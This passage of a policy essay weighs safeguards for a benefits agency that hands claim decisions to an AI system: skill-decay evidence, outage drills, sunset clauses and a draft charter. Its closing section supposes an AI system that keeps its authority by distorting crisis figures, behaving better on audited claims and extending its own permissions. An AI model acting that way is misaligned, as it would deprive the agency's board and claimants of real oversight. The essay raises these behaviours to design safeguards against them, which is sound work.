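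Lalmahomed and colleagues also recorded 26 medication errors among the 47 patients whose records moved to paper. Without the unit's usual error rate, nobody can tell how many of those errors the switch caused. The benefits agency should therefore have its assessors check a sample of the AI system's decisions in the same way.

Throughput depends on how much work arrives. Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Israel lost all its computers to a ransomware attack in October 2021. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) compares the following eight weeks with the same period in 2019. Operations fell from 243 a week to 143, and bed occupancy fell from 83 to 64 percent. Much of the drop was deliberate, since the hospital postponed operations that could wait and ambulances took patients elsewhere. The number of heart catheterisations, which are often urgent, hardly changed. A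 benefits agency can't send its claimants to another agency, so its backlog would grow instead.

### How quickly people lose a skill

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and it has affected some of their skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time, flew with different amounts of automation and then without the computer that normally guides the aircraft along its route.

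Their hand-flying had held up well. They made few serious errors, although only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells them how to steer. They did worse at reasoning about the flight. All but one could still find a radio beacon and fly to it, but seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

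The pilots also had trouble with faulty instruments. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings and made one altimeter give false readings. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but only 69 percent checked the other altimeters, and 75 percent strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven pilots had practised with puzzling readings at least sometimes in their airline's training, but did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

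The experiment included only sixteen volunteer pilots, and nobody had tested them before they began using automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that people lose track of work they have stopped following. A caseworker returning to claims might remember how to use the software but miss a contradiction between two documents, so drills should include unusual claims as well as typical ones.

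*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates how fast unused skills fade. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, but took about 13 months to lose half their gains in speed. Caseworkers back from a long break could therefore work at nearly their old pace while making more mistakes, and a manager who counted only finished claims would not notice.

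These estimates come from skills with a physical component, and deciding a claim has almost none. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), an earlier review of 53 articles, found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. But experienced caseworkers may forget more slowly than people who have just finished a course. If the 6.5-month estimate applied to them and the loss were steady, they would lose nearly a quarter of their gains in three months, so a quarterly drill is a reasonable starting point. The agency should score the first hours separately, because people relearn as they work and a whole day's average would hide a poor start.

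#### Endoscopists after AI

The best-known study of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

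But the centres did not introduce AI at random, and two three-month periods can differ in patients, season or trends already under way. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as an early signal, which seems right for a single study in one country.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. In the study, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, the measure the Norwegian registry uses in place of the adenoma rate.

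| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept part of their improvement, but the difference disappeared after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the patients' age. Some of these doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a relative drop as large as the Polish one but allows a fall to about 23 percent.

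Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for a benefits agency, though its first days without the system could still go badly. An average might not show this early drop, because a doctor who did poorly in the first ten examinations and well in the next hundred would have a nearly normal average.

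Doctors in both countries also kept doing the examinations themselves while AI pointed things out. Caseworkers who stop deciding claims altogether lose far more practice, so the Norwegian result is limited reassurance for them.

### Hospitals that lost their computers

When a hospital's computers fail, its staff have to take over the work whether or not they have practised. In 2016 ransomware shut down every system at a 300-bed hospital on the US East Coast for about 48 hours. Its laboratory had held some drills for a computer failure, but its emergency department had held no comprehensive ones.

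The laboratory kept working, with staff running the testing machines disconnected from the network and copying orders and results by hand. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2019) reports that tests took 20 minutes longer on average, an increase of 62 percent. The real delay was probably greater, because the paper forms rarely recorded when a result reached the doctor, and staff remembered waits of several hours. Another hospital in the same group kept such poor paper records that researchers could not use them, which is why a drill needs someone whose only job is to write down times.

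Part of the delay came from outside the laboratory. Doctors and nurses kept ordering the full range of tests, unaware that laboratory staff had to do by hand what machines usually did. A drill limited to the laboratory could not have exposed this problem. Nurses had no formal training for outages and turned to older colleagues who remembered paper records, who became overloaded. ASPR TRACIE's *Information Technology Failures*, guidance from the US health department, warns that a growing number of hospital staff have never used paper records and may not know how to calculate a drip rate.

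Without rehearsal, people may not even know who is in charge. When the WannaCry ransomware hit England's National Health Service (NHS) in May 2017, the health department had a plan for such attacks but had not tested it locally. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation*, the NHS had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack either, and at first it was unclear who should lead the response.

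After a cyberattack on February 19, 2026, staff at the University of Mississippi Medical Center worked for nine days from paper charts, some for the first time in their careers, and without Wi-Fi or telephone lines, according to Dilworth (2026), in *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*. The centre also cancelled appointments and non-urgent operations. It credited its monitoring systems and recovery procedures for the quick recovery, whereas the University of Vermont's hospital had gone without electronic records for 28 days in 2020. A short outage mainly reflects how fast technicians restored the computers, and it is poor evidence of how well staff worked without them.

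In the hospital cases, units that had prepared, such as the London intensive care unit and the American laboratory, kept essential work going, though with delays and mistakes. None of the cases has a similar unprepared unit for comparison, so they can't show how much the preparation helped.

### Power companies and technology companies

GridEx, the largest security exercise for North America's electricity grid, takes place every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They practised their emergency plans for two days, and a tabletop exercise followed on the third.

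The exercises find weaknesses. HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* reported that participants in 2021 concluded a complex attack would strain communications so badly that it could "essentially halt the grid restoration process." Participants in another tabletop exercise considered the complete loss of the links that carry data between control centres. Nobody practised a fallback, but the resulting report, as the American Public Power Association describes it, recommended that the industry look into running a basic grid with minimal data and manual methods.

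Communications came up again in 2023, when executives discussed ways to keep voice and data links running. Backup networks are expensive and take years to build, so the repeated discussion doesn't prove that the earlier exercise was a formality. But an exercise can reveal a weakness without obliging anyone to fix it. Manny Cancel, the head of the organisation that runs GridEx, told reporters that the lessons are worthless unless people apply them, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. Some companies had begun to act on the recommendations by then.

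Technology companies practise much more often, and on the systems their customers are using. Netflix has a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The company also rehearsed moving all its traffic out of a region of Amazon's data centres. When one of those regions had serious trouble in September 2015, Netflix moved its traffic elsewhere, as it had rehearsed, and its customers noticed little.

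Facebook's drills had more mixed results. The company regularly took whole data centre regions offline in what it called storm drills. On October 4, 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut off all its data centres, and its services went down for about six hours. Engineers said the drills had helped them bring services back without overloading the systems. But they had never practised losing the whole network. The failure disabled many of the tools they would have used to fix it, and it took them time to get access to the equipment inside the data centres.

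These exercises mostly replace one set of machines with another. They offer good evidence that frequent, realistic failures reveal hidden dependencies, but little evidence about people resuming the making of decisions that require judgement.

A drill is turning into a formality when participants know the date and scenario in advance, the organisers report attendance instead of results, and nothing changes afterwards. A long run of perfect scores is also a warning sign, because the test may have become too easy.

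### What a drill on 500 claims can show

Suppose the benefits agency randomly picks 500 claims and 25 caseworkers on a normal day. Each caseworker decides 20 claims without seeing the AI system's answer. Outside assessors later find that 30 of the decisions were wrong, an error rate of 6 percent. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500), or 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 4 and 8 percent.

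In a month of 20 working days, all 250 caseworkers would decide 100,000 claims. If they were as accurate as in the drill, they would get about 4,000 to 8,000 wrong. The agency can use that range to plan appeals staffing. It can also be confident that its caseworkers have not forgotten the job, because an office that got 15 percent of claims wrong would almost never make as few as 30 mistakes in 500.

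The result can't show whether the caseworkers have become slightly worse. If they got 5 percent wrong before the delegation and their skills haven't changed, they would still make 30 or more mistakes, or at least 6 percent, in nearly one drill in five. The agency should therefore set the mark for failure higher, at 40 mistakes, or 8 percent. Caseworkers with a true error rate of 5 percent would then fail less than once in 100 drills, and those whose error rate had doubled to 10 percent would fail about 94 percent of the time.

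The margin may also be too narrow. The formula treats the 500 decisions as independent, but a caseworker who misunderstands a rule will get several claims wrong. If the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.05, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as large, and the margin grows to 2.9 points. If 100 caseworkers decided five claims each, the margin would be 2.3 points.

The drill is a weaker test of how caseworkers handle rare kinds of claim. If 2 percent of claims are unusually complicated, the drill contains about ten of them. The caseworkers could decide all ten correctly and still have a true error rate as high as 26 percent on such claims. The agency can add extra complicated claims to the drill, as long as it reports those results separately.

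The 500 claims are also only half of one percent of a month's work. People can concentrate for a day in a way they can't keep up for four weeks, and no backlog builds up in a one-day drill. Recording the hours worked can still give an early warning that the pace is too slow. If the 25 caseworkers needed nine hours instead of eight, 250 caseworkers working at that pace would decide about 4,440 claims in a normal day, and after a month the agency would be about 11,000 claims behind. The agency would miss the problem if the caseworkers stayed late to protect their score and nobody recorded it. A week-long drill would be better evidence about a month, though still too short for most resignations and long illnesses to affect the result.

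### Harm, cost and calm conditions

Drills on real claims can harm claimants. If the AI system gets 2 percent of claims wrong and caseworkers get 6 percent wrong, a drill on 500 claims causes 20 extra mistakes, and four drills a year cause 80. But suppose the caseworkers' error rate would rise to 10 percent without drills. Regular drills would then prevent 4,000 mistakes in a month when caseworkers had to decide all 100,000 claims. On these figures, the drills prevent more mistakes on average than they cause if the chance of such a month is more than 2 percent a year.

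The weakest part of that calculation is the assumption that drills keep the error rate down, because practice with puzzling instruments did not measurably help the pilots. As with the live human share, a second caseworker can check decisions before they take effect, and hospitals can practise on simulated patients. Hospitals have particular reason to practise. Dilworth cites University of Minnesota research in which deaths among Medicare patients rose by 34 to 38 percent in hospitals under ransomware attack.

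Managers under pressure are also likely to cancel or postpone drills first, because no claimant is waiting for them. Deciding 500 claims takes 25 working days and checking them takes about another 25, but together that is only 0.3 percent of the caseworkers' time in a quarter. The agency could allow one postponement of two weeks and publish the date of every drill it has held, so that people outside can see any gap.

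A drill on an ordinary day is a fair rehearsal for a planned end to the delegation, when claims are back to 5,000 a day, everyone knows the date, and the system's records are still available. The objection that a calm drill proves little about a crisis is right about a sudden failure, when 40,000 claims are arriving each day and the telephones may not work either.

Caseworkers can practise choosing which claims to decide first, since 250 of them could not decide 40,000 claims a day however much they practised. In a harder drill, the agency could give 25 caseworkers 4,000 claims, of which 400 are urgent, and count how many of the urgent ones they decide by the end of the day. If sorting takes 30 seconds per claim, it takes up about four of the 25 caseworker-days available, and the remaining time is just enough to decide all 400. If sorting takes a minute per claim, nearly 70 urgent claims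 are still undecided at the end of the day.

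## How the four safeguards depend on one another

When the benefits agency's board votes on whether to renew the AI system's authority, it has to consider what would happen immediately after a refusal. That depends on how many caseworkers are left and whether anyone has recently checked that they can still do the job. Each safeguard can therefore seem sound by itself but fail because another is missing.

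### Expiry dates and caseworkers

Suppose claims are back to 5,000 a day, caseworkers get 5 percent of their decisions wrong, and the board considers an undecided claim half as harmful as a wrong decision. The board should let the system's authority lapse only if the system does more harm than the caseworkers' mistakes and the backlog together. The table shows how inaccurate the system must be for a lapse to be the better choice.

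| Caseworkers left | Claims undecided each day | Wrong decisions by caseworkers each day | System error rate that justifies a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 250 | Above 5% |
| 150 | 2,000 | 150 | Above 23% |
| 50 | 4,000 | 50 | Above 41% |

With 150 caseworkers, a lapse does as much harm as 1,150 wrong decisions a day (150 plus half of 2,000). The board should then keep even a system that gets a fifth of its claims wrong, and managers who know this have little reason to fear the expiry date.

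An institution without human capacity can still get rid of a particular AI system, but it will probably replace it with another one. The Pentagon's leaders ordered Claude's removal without having a substitute ready, then filled the gap with other companies' models. An expiry date can also win concessions from people who would never accept a lapse. Congress made most of its changes to Section 702 when renewing it, and the agency's board could likewise demand a lower error rate before voting to renew.

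An expiry date also makes it easier to justify keeping caseworkers on during the delegation. Replacing those who leave costs about $13 million more over two years than letting the workforce shrink. If the delegation has no end, the extra annual cost rises towards the full payroll of $15 million, and someone in the finance department will eventually propose cutting it. With an expiry date, managers can reply that the agency may need those caseworkers on the day the delegation ends.

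A fallback can survive without such a date if people use it every day, as the American radio beacons have. This is another reason to give caseworkers a share of the live claims.

### What a drill result can do

A successful drill is evidence that the board can refuse renewal fairly safely. But 25 good caseworkers could pass the drill in an agency that had only 25 left, so the board also has to know the headcount.

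A failed drill shows that people cannot take over from the system, which gives managers who want to keep it an argument for doing so. The Pentagon's exemptions similarly favoured units with no alternative to Claude. The agency can reverse managers' incentive by making a passed drill a condition of renewal, so that those who want to keep the system have to make sure their caseworkers can do its work.

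If the penalty for failing a drill is losing the whole system, though, the agency would lose it just when nobody can do the system's work, so the board will probably waive the rule. A smaller penalty is more credible. After a failed drill, the system could lose only its power to refuse claims. If it would refuse one claim in ten, caseworkers would receive 500 extra claims on a normal day, enough work for 25 people. Managers would want to avoid that, but the agency could bear it, even at the height of the crisis.

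### How long a wind-down takes

An end declaration starts a wind-down, and the number of caseworkers determines how long the wind-down has to be. If all 250 are still there and have kept in practice, they should be able to take over in 21 days. If only 150 remain, 25 of them have to spend 85 working days, or 17 weeks, training 100 recruits, so the system would stay in charge for about four months after the emergency had officially ended.

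Some declarations don't need a handover. Australia could shut down its COVIDSafe app without one because human contact tracers had been doing the work all along. Capacity matters when people have stopped doing work that will still need doing after the crisis.

An end declaration also needs an expiry date behind it, which forces a vote if nobody ever declares the emergency over.

### Writing the rules before a crisis

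Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends drafting treaties and institutional protocols before an AI crisis, arguing that decision-makers will have little time and should not have to negotiate from scratch. Its example is a US-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Drafters would settle the scope and main obligations beforehand and make other parts modular, so that governments could fit them to the crisis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) similarly proposes that AI developers commit to safety measures ahead of time.

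The benefits agency has another reason to write its rules early. Before a crisis, its managers don't yet depend on the system, and all 250 caseworkers are available to explain what a handover would require. A supplier competing for the contract may also accept an end date it would resist once the agency depended on its product.

Several American bills would set terms for future emergencies. Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the best known of them in the House on August 20, 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and each yearly renewal would also need approval. Congress could also strike individual powers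 from the president's list. If Congress did not approve an emergency, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of that presidential term.

The bill has a large exemption. Emergencies that use only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, would stay under the old procedure. Cohen cites the emergency dating from Jimmy Carter's presidency as a reason for reform, but that emergency imposes sanctions on Iran, so the exemption would probably cover it.

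EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin would allow only 10 to 14 days before Congress has to act. Another bill in the U.S. Congress would allow 20 days but count only days when each chamber is in session, so a long recess would prolong the emergency.

#### The case against drafting early

The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* points out that emergencies are unforeseeable by definition. Lawmakers who write the powers in advance may therefore misjudge what a crisis will require. The benefits agency might write rules for a surge in claims and then suffer a cyberattack that erases its records. The agency would still receive 5,000 claims a day, far below the threshold for using the AI system, but its caseworkers could not decide them without the records.

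Ready-made rules might also tempt officials to declare emergencies. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that countries without constitutional emergency rules declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them, which counts against the worry. But where the rules made declaring an emergency easier, governments declared more of them after natural disasters, though not during political turmoil. These are correlations, and countries without written rules may differ in other ways.

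A surge in benefit claims is more like a flood than a coup, because few people will dispute that it is happening. The agency should therefore expect managers to use an easy procedure often, and make the delegation as hard to start as to renew. The best compromise is probably close to the Chatham House model. Before the crisis, the agency would fix the rules that protect the return to human decisions, such as who votes on renewal. The board could adjust the other rules once it knew what kind of crisis it faced.

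### Lessons from administrative law

After a few months the AI system will have handled more claims than any caseworker ever will, and the board will be unable to judge most of its decisions directly. Legislatures have long had this problem with expert agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for solutions in US administrative law, which Congress and the courts use to control agencies that know more than their overseers and may drift from their purpose. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI and calls the analysis preliminary, but most of its lessons also apply to a benefits agency.

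One safeguard is to delegate for a limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. In *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, Farber (2026) agrees with Justice Gorsuch that broad emergency delegations invite abuse, but rejects his remedy. For an AI system, "decide claims under the existing rules" is a narrow enough instruction, but "manage the emergency" is too broad. Caputo also suggests that people might keep some decisions entirely for themselves.

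Procedure can partly make up for missing expertise. A judge who can't tell whether a technical standard is right can still check that the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons too.

Reasons are weaker evidence when software writes them, because a language model can produce a good argument for either of two answers, as the coin-flip trial with professional analysts showed. But the agency can test these reasons. If the stated reason for refusing a claim was that the claimant's income was too high, staff can lower the income in a copy of the file and run it again. A second refusal means the stated reason was at best incomplete. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more than courts can learn about officials' motives.

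US agencies also have to publish proposed rules and consider public comments. Claimants may know about problems that no audit has found, such as a form that rejects foreign addresses, so the board should hear from them before it votes.

Caputo's last lesson is that relying on someone more competent is often sensible. Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do everything agencies do, but it never has to take over an agency's daily work, because it can rewrite the agency's powers and leave other officials to use them. The benefits agency, by contrast, may have to do the AI system's work itself, so administrative law is a better guide to supervising the system than to replacing it.

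### A charter for the benefits agency

The agency could adopt the following charter before any crisis. Under the charter, a separate office counts first applications before they reach the AI system.

1. Scope. The system may approve or refuse new claims under the existing rules. The board may start the delegation, with five of its nine votes, once first applications have averaged more than 10,000 a day for a week.
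2. Decisions reserved to people. Only caseworkers decide appeals, penalties for fraud and the recovery of past payments. Only the board may change the instructions that the system follows.
3. Term. The delegation lasts 90 calendar days, and nobody may suspend the count.
4. Renewal. The board may renew for 90 days at a time. It needs five votes while first applications average more than 10,000 a day, and seven votes otherwise. From the fourth renewal on, it always needs seven votes and must have begun to review the system as ordinary automation. Ten days before each vote, auditors whom the managers do not appoint publish the error rates of the system and the caseworkers, and claimants may comment.
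5. Drill. During each term, 25 caseworkers decide 500 randomly chosen claims in eight hours without seeing the system's answers. They pass if outside assessors find fewer than 40 mistakes. After a failed or cancelled drill, the board may renew for only 30 days, and caseworkers decide every refusal until they pass a repeat.
6. Live human share. Caseworkers decide at least 1,000 randomly chosen new claims a day, and each of them does so at least one day a week. The agency keeps 250 trained caseworkers and replaces those who leave.
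7. End declaration. The emergency is over when first applications have averaged no more than 5,000 a day for four weeks. A panel of three outsiders may postpone this once, by 30 days, if it explains in writing why the figure is misleading.
8. Wind-down. Within 21 days of an end declaration or a refused renewal, the system stops deciding claims. Caseworkers take a third of new claims in the first week, two thirds in the second and all of them in the third. If there are more claims than they can decide, they take the urgent ones, and the agency pays other claimants a flat provisional amount.
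9. Data and contracts. The supplier returns every file in readable form, with the original documents and the reasons for each decision, and then deletes its copies. Every emergency contract and software permission ends with the wind-down. Claimants' appeals and lawsuits continue.
10. Substitution. After the wind-down, no software may decide claims or recommend decisions under any other rule, contract or budget until the board has approved it through an ordinary review. A new emergency delegation within a year needs as many votes as the last renewal would have.
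11. Enforcement and changes. Any claimant may ask a court to enforce the charter. Changing it takes seven votes, and the change has to name the clause it replaces.

Parts of the last three clauses come from the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would terminate contracts made under emergency authority, preserve pending lawsuits, and allow a later law to override it only if that law does so in specific terms. The right to sue reflects Braver and Somin's argument that reform requires both new legislation and judges who do not defer to the executive (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026).

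The tenth clause mentions budgets, following a recommendation in *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO, to forbid presidents from using an emergency declaration for spending that Congress has rejected. Research on governments also supports a broad bar on substitution. *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) found that states of emergency and executive decrees substitute for each other, so limiting one may only increase the use of the other. It also found that the return to normal takes longer when an emergency gives the executive more additional power, which is a reason to keep the first clause narrow.

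The renewal clause differs from Ackerman's rising majorities, which depend only on time. Under the charter, a simple majority is enough for renewal during the first year as long as claims stay high.

#### If the crisis ends quickly

Suppose claims fall to 4,500 a day after 35 days. The four-week average meets the threshold on day 63, and the system stops on day 84, six days before its term expires. Because the agency has kept 250 caseworkers in practice, the handover should go smoothly.

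Caseworkers could have decided every claim from day 35, but the system still decides about 70,000 of them during the four-week wait (3,500 on each of 20 working days). A shorter wait would reduce that number but raise the risk of ending the delegation during a brief lull.

The charter fails if claims then climb back to 8,000 a day. That is too few to start a new delegation but 3,000 more than caseworkers can decide, so the backlog grows by 60,000 claims a month. The agency could lower the starting threshold to 6,000, but managers could then bring the system back whenever the agency had a busy week. Overtime and provisional payments are a better response to a short second wave, though they would not be enough for a long one.

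#### If the crisis never clearly ends

If claims level off at 8,000 a day, the condition for an end declaration is never met, and only the expiry date limits the delegation. Each renewal needs seven votes, and the board has good reason to give them because refusing would leave 3,000 claims undecided every day.

After about a year, the charter requires the board to treat the question as an ordinary one. Deciding 8,000 claims a day takes 400 caseworkers, which would cost another $9 million a year. The board can ask the government for that money or approve the software permanently after a full review, and it must defend its choice in public. Either outcome is better than continuing to claim an emergency that everyone knows doesn't exist.

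But the board can't create the money. If the government refuses to pay and three members also refuse to approve the software, the charter requires the agency to stop using a system it cannot replace. Managers might then keep it running anyway. Governments have broken legal limits on emergency powers in a similar way. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries that required a second chamber of parliament to approve them.

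That finding suggests that a demanding vote should come with a lawful fallback in case the vote fails. It does not show that strict rules cause violations, since a procedure with more steps can go wrong in more ways. The charter's fallback is the provisional payment, which would keep most claimants housed and fed but leave the agency correcting payments for months.

#### If the AI proves better than the caseworkers

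Suppose the system gets 2 percent of claims wrong and the caseworkers 5 percent. When claims fall to 5,000 a day, the charter returns the work to people, and mistakes rise from 100 a day to 250. If an ordinary review takes six months, the delay causes about 18,000 extra mistakes.

The live human share can shorten that delay considerably. Caseworkers are already deciding 1,000 random claims a day without seeing the system's answers, and the system can process the same claims without its answers taking effect. Assessors then need to examine only the claims on which the system and the caseworkers disagree, at most 70 a day. Claims that both got wrong add equally to both error rates, so they don't affect the difference between the rates. After three months the agency will have compared 60,000 claims, and the review can be nearly finished when the emergency ends.

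An average can still hide unfairness. For example, the system might make most of its mistakes on claims from people with irregular work, while the caseworkers' mistakes are spread more evenly. The review should therefore break down the results by type of claimant.

Chachko and Linos, writing in Lawfare, would be less worried about a crisis leading to permanent change. They see great potential in using emergency powers for lasting reform but also a large opening for abuse, so they would allow it only under restrictive conditions, starting with a severe external crisis. The charter is stricter because evidence from the emergency can support a permanent change, but making that change still requires a separate decision.

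The charter fails after the board makes that decision, because no clause requires the agency to keep 250 caseworkers or hold drills once the system is ordinary automation. The system's good record is then the strongest argument for cutting both. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, describes this as a paradox in which oversight becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more capable, although neglecting it has greater consequences. Nobody has yet tested the framework in the field.

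Bara proposes levels of autonomy that an institution can reverse, with measurable criteria for moving between them. The board could make its permanent approval conditional on such criteria. For example, if the system's error rate rose above 4 percent for two months in a row, caseworkers would decide all refusals again. That would require keeping a core team indefinitely, but a future board could abolish the team with seven votes.

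### If the system acts to keep its authority

The whole charter assumes that the AI system does not act to keep its authority. Chatham House mentions growing evidence of deceptive behaviour in existing models, so institutions should not take this assumption for granted.

If the assumption is false, the end declaration probably weakens most, because a system that processes every claim can distort many of the figures that show whether the crisis is over. Renewal votes also weaken, because a system that could recognise audited claims might decide those more carefully than the rest, and one with access to its own permissions could extend them. Drills remain useful as long as people choose the claims and score the results without the system's help.

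Parallel human capacity should hold up best, since caseworkers can decide claims whether or not the system cooperates. But they would need original documents that the system could not alter, and they would have to decide without its advice.
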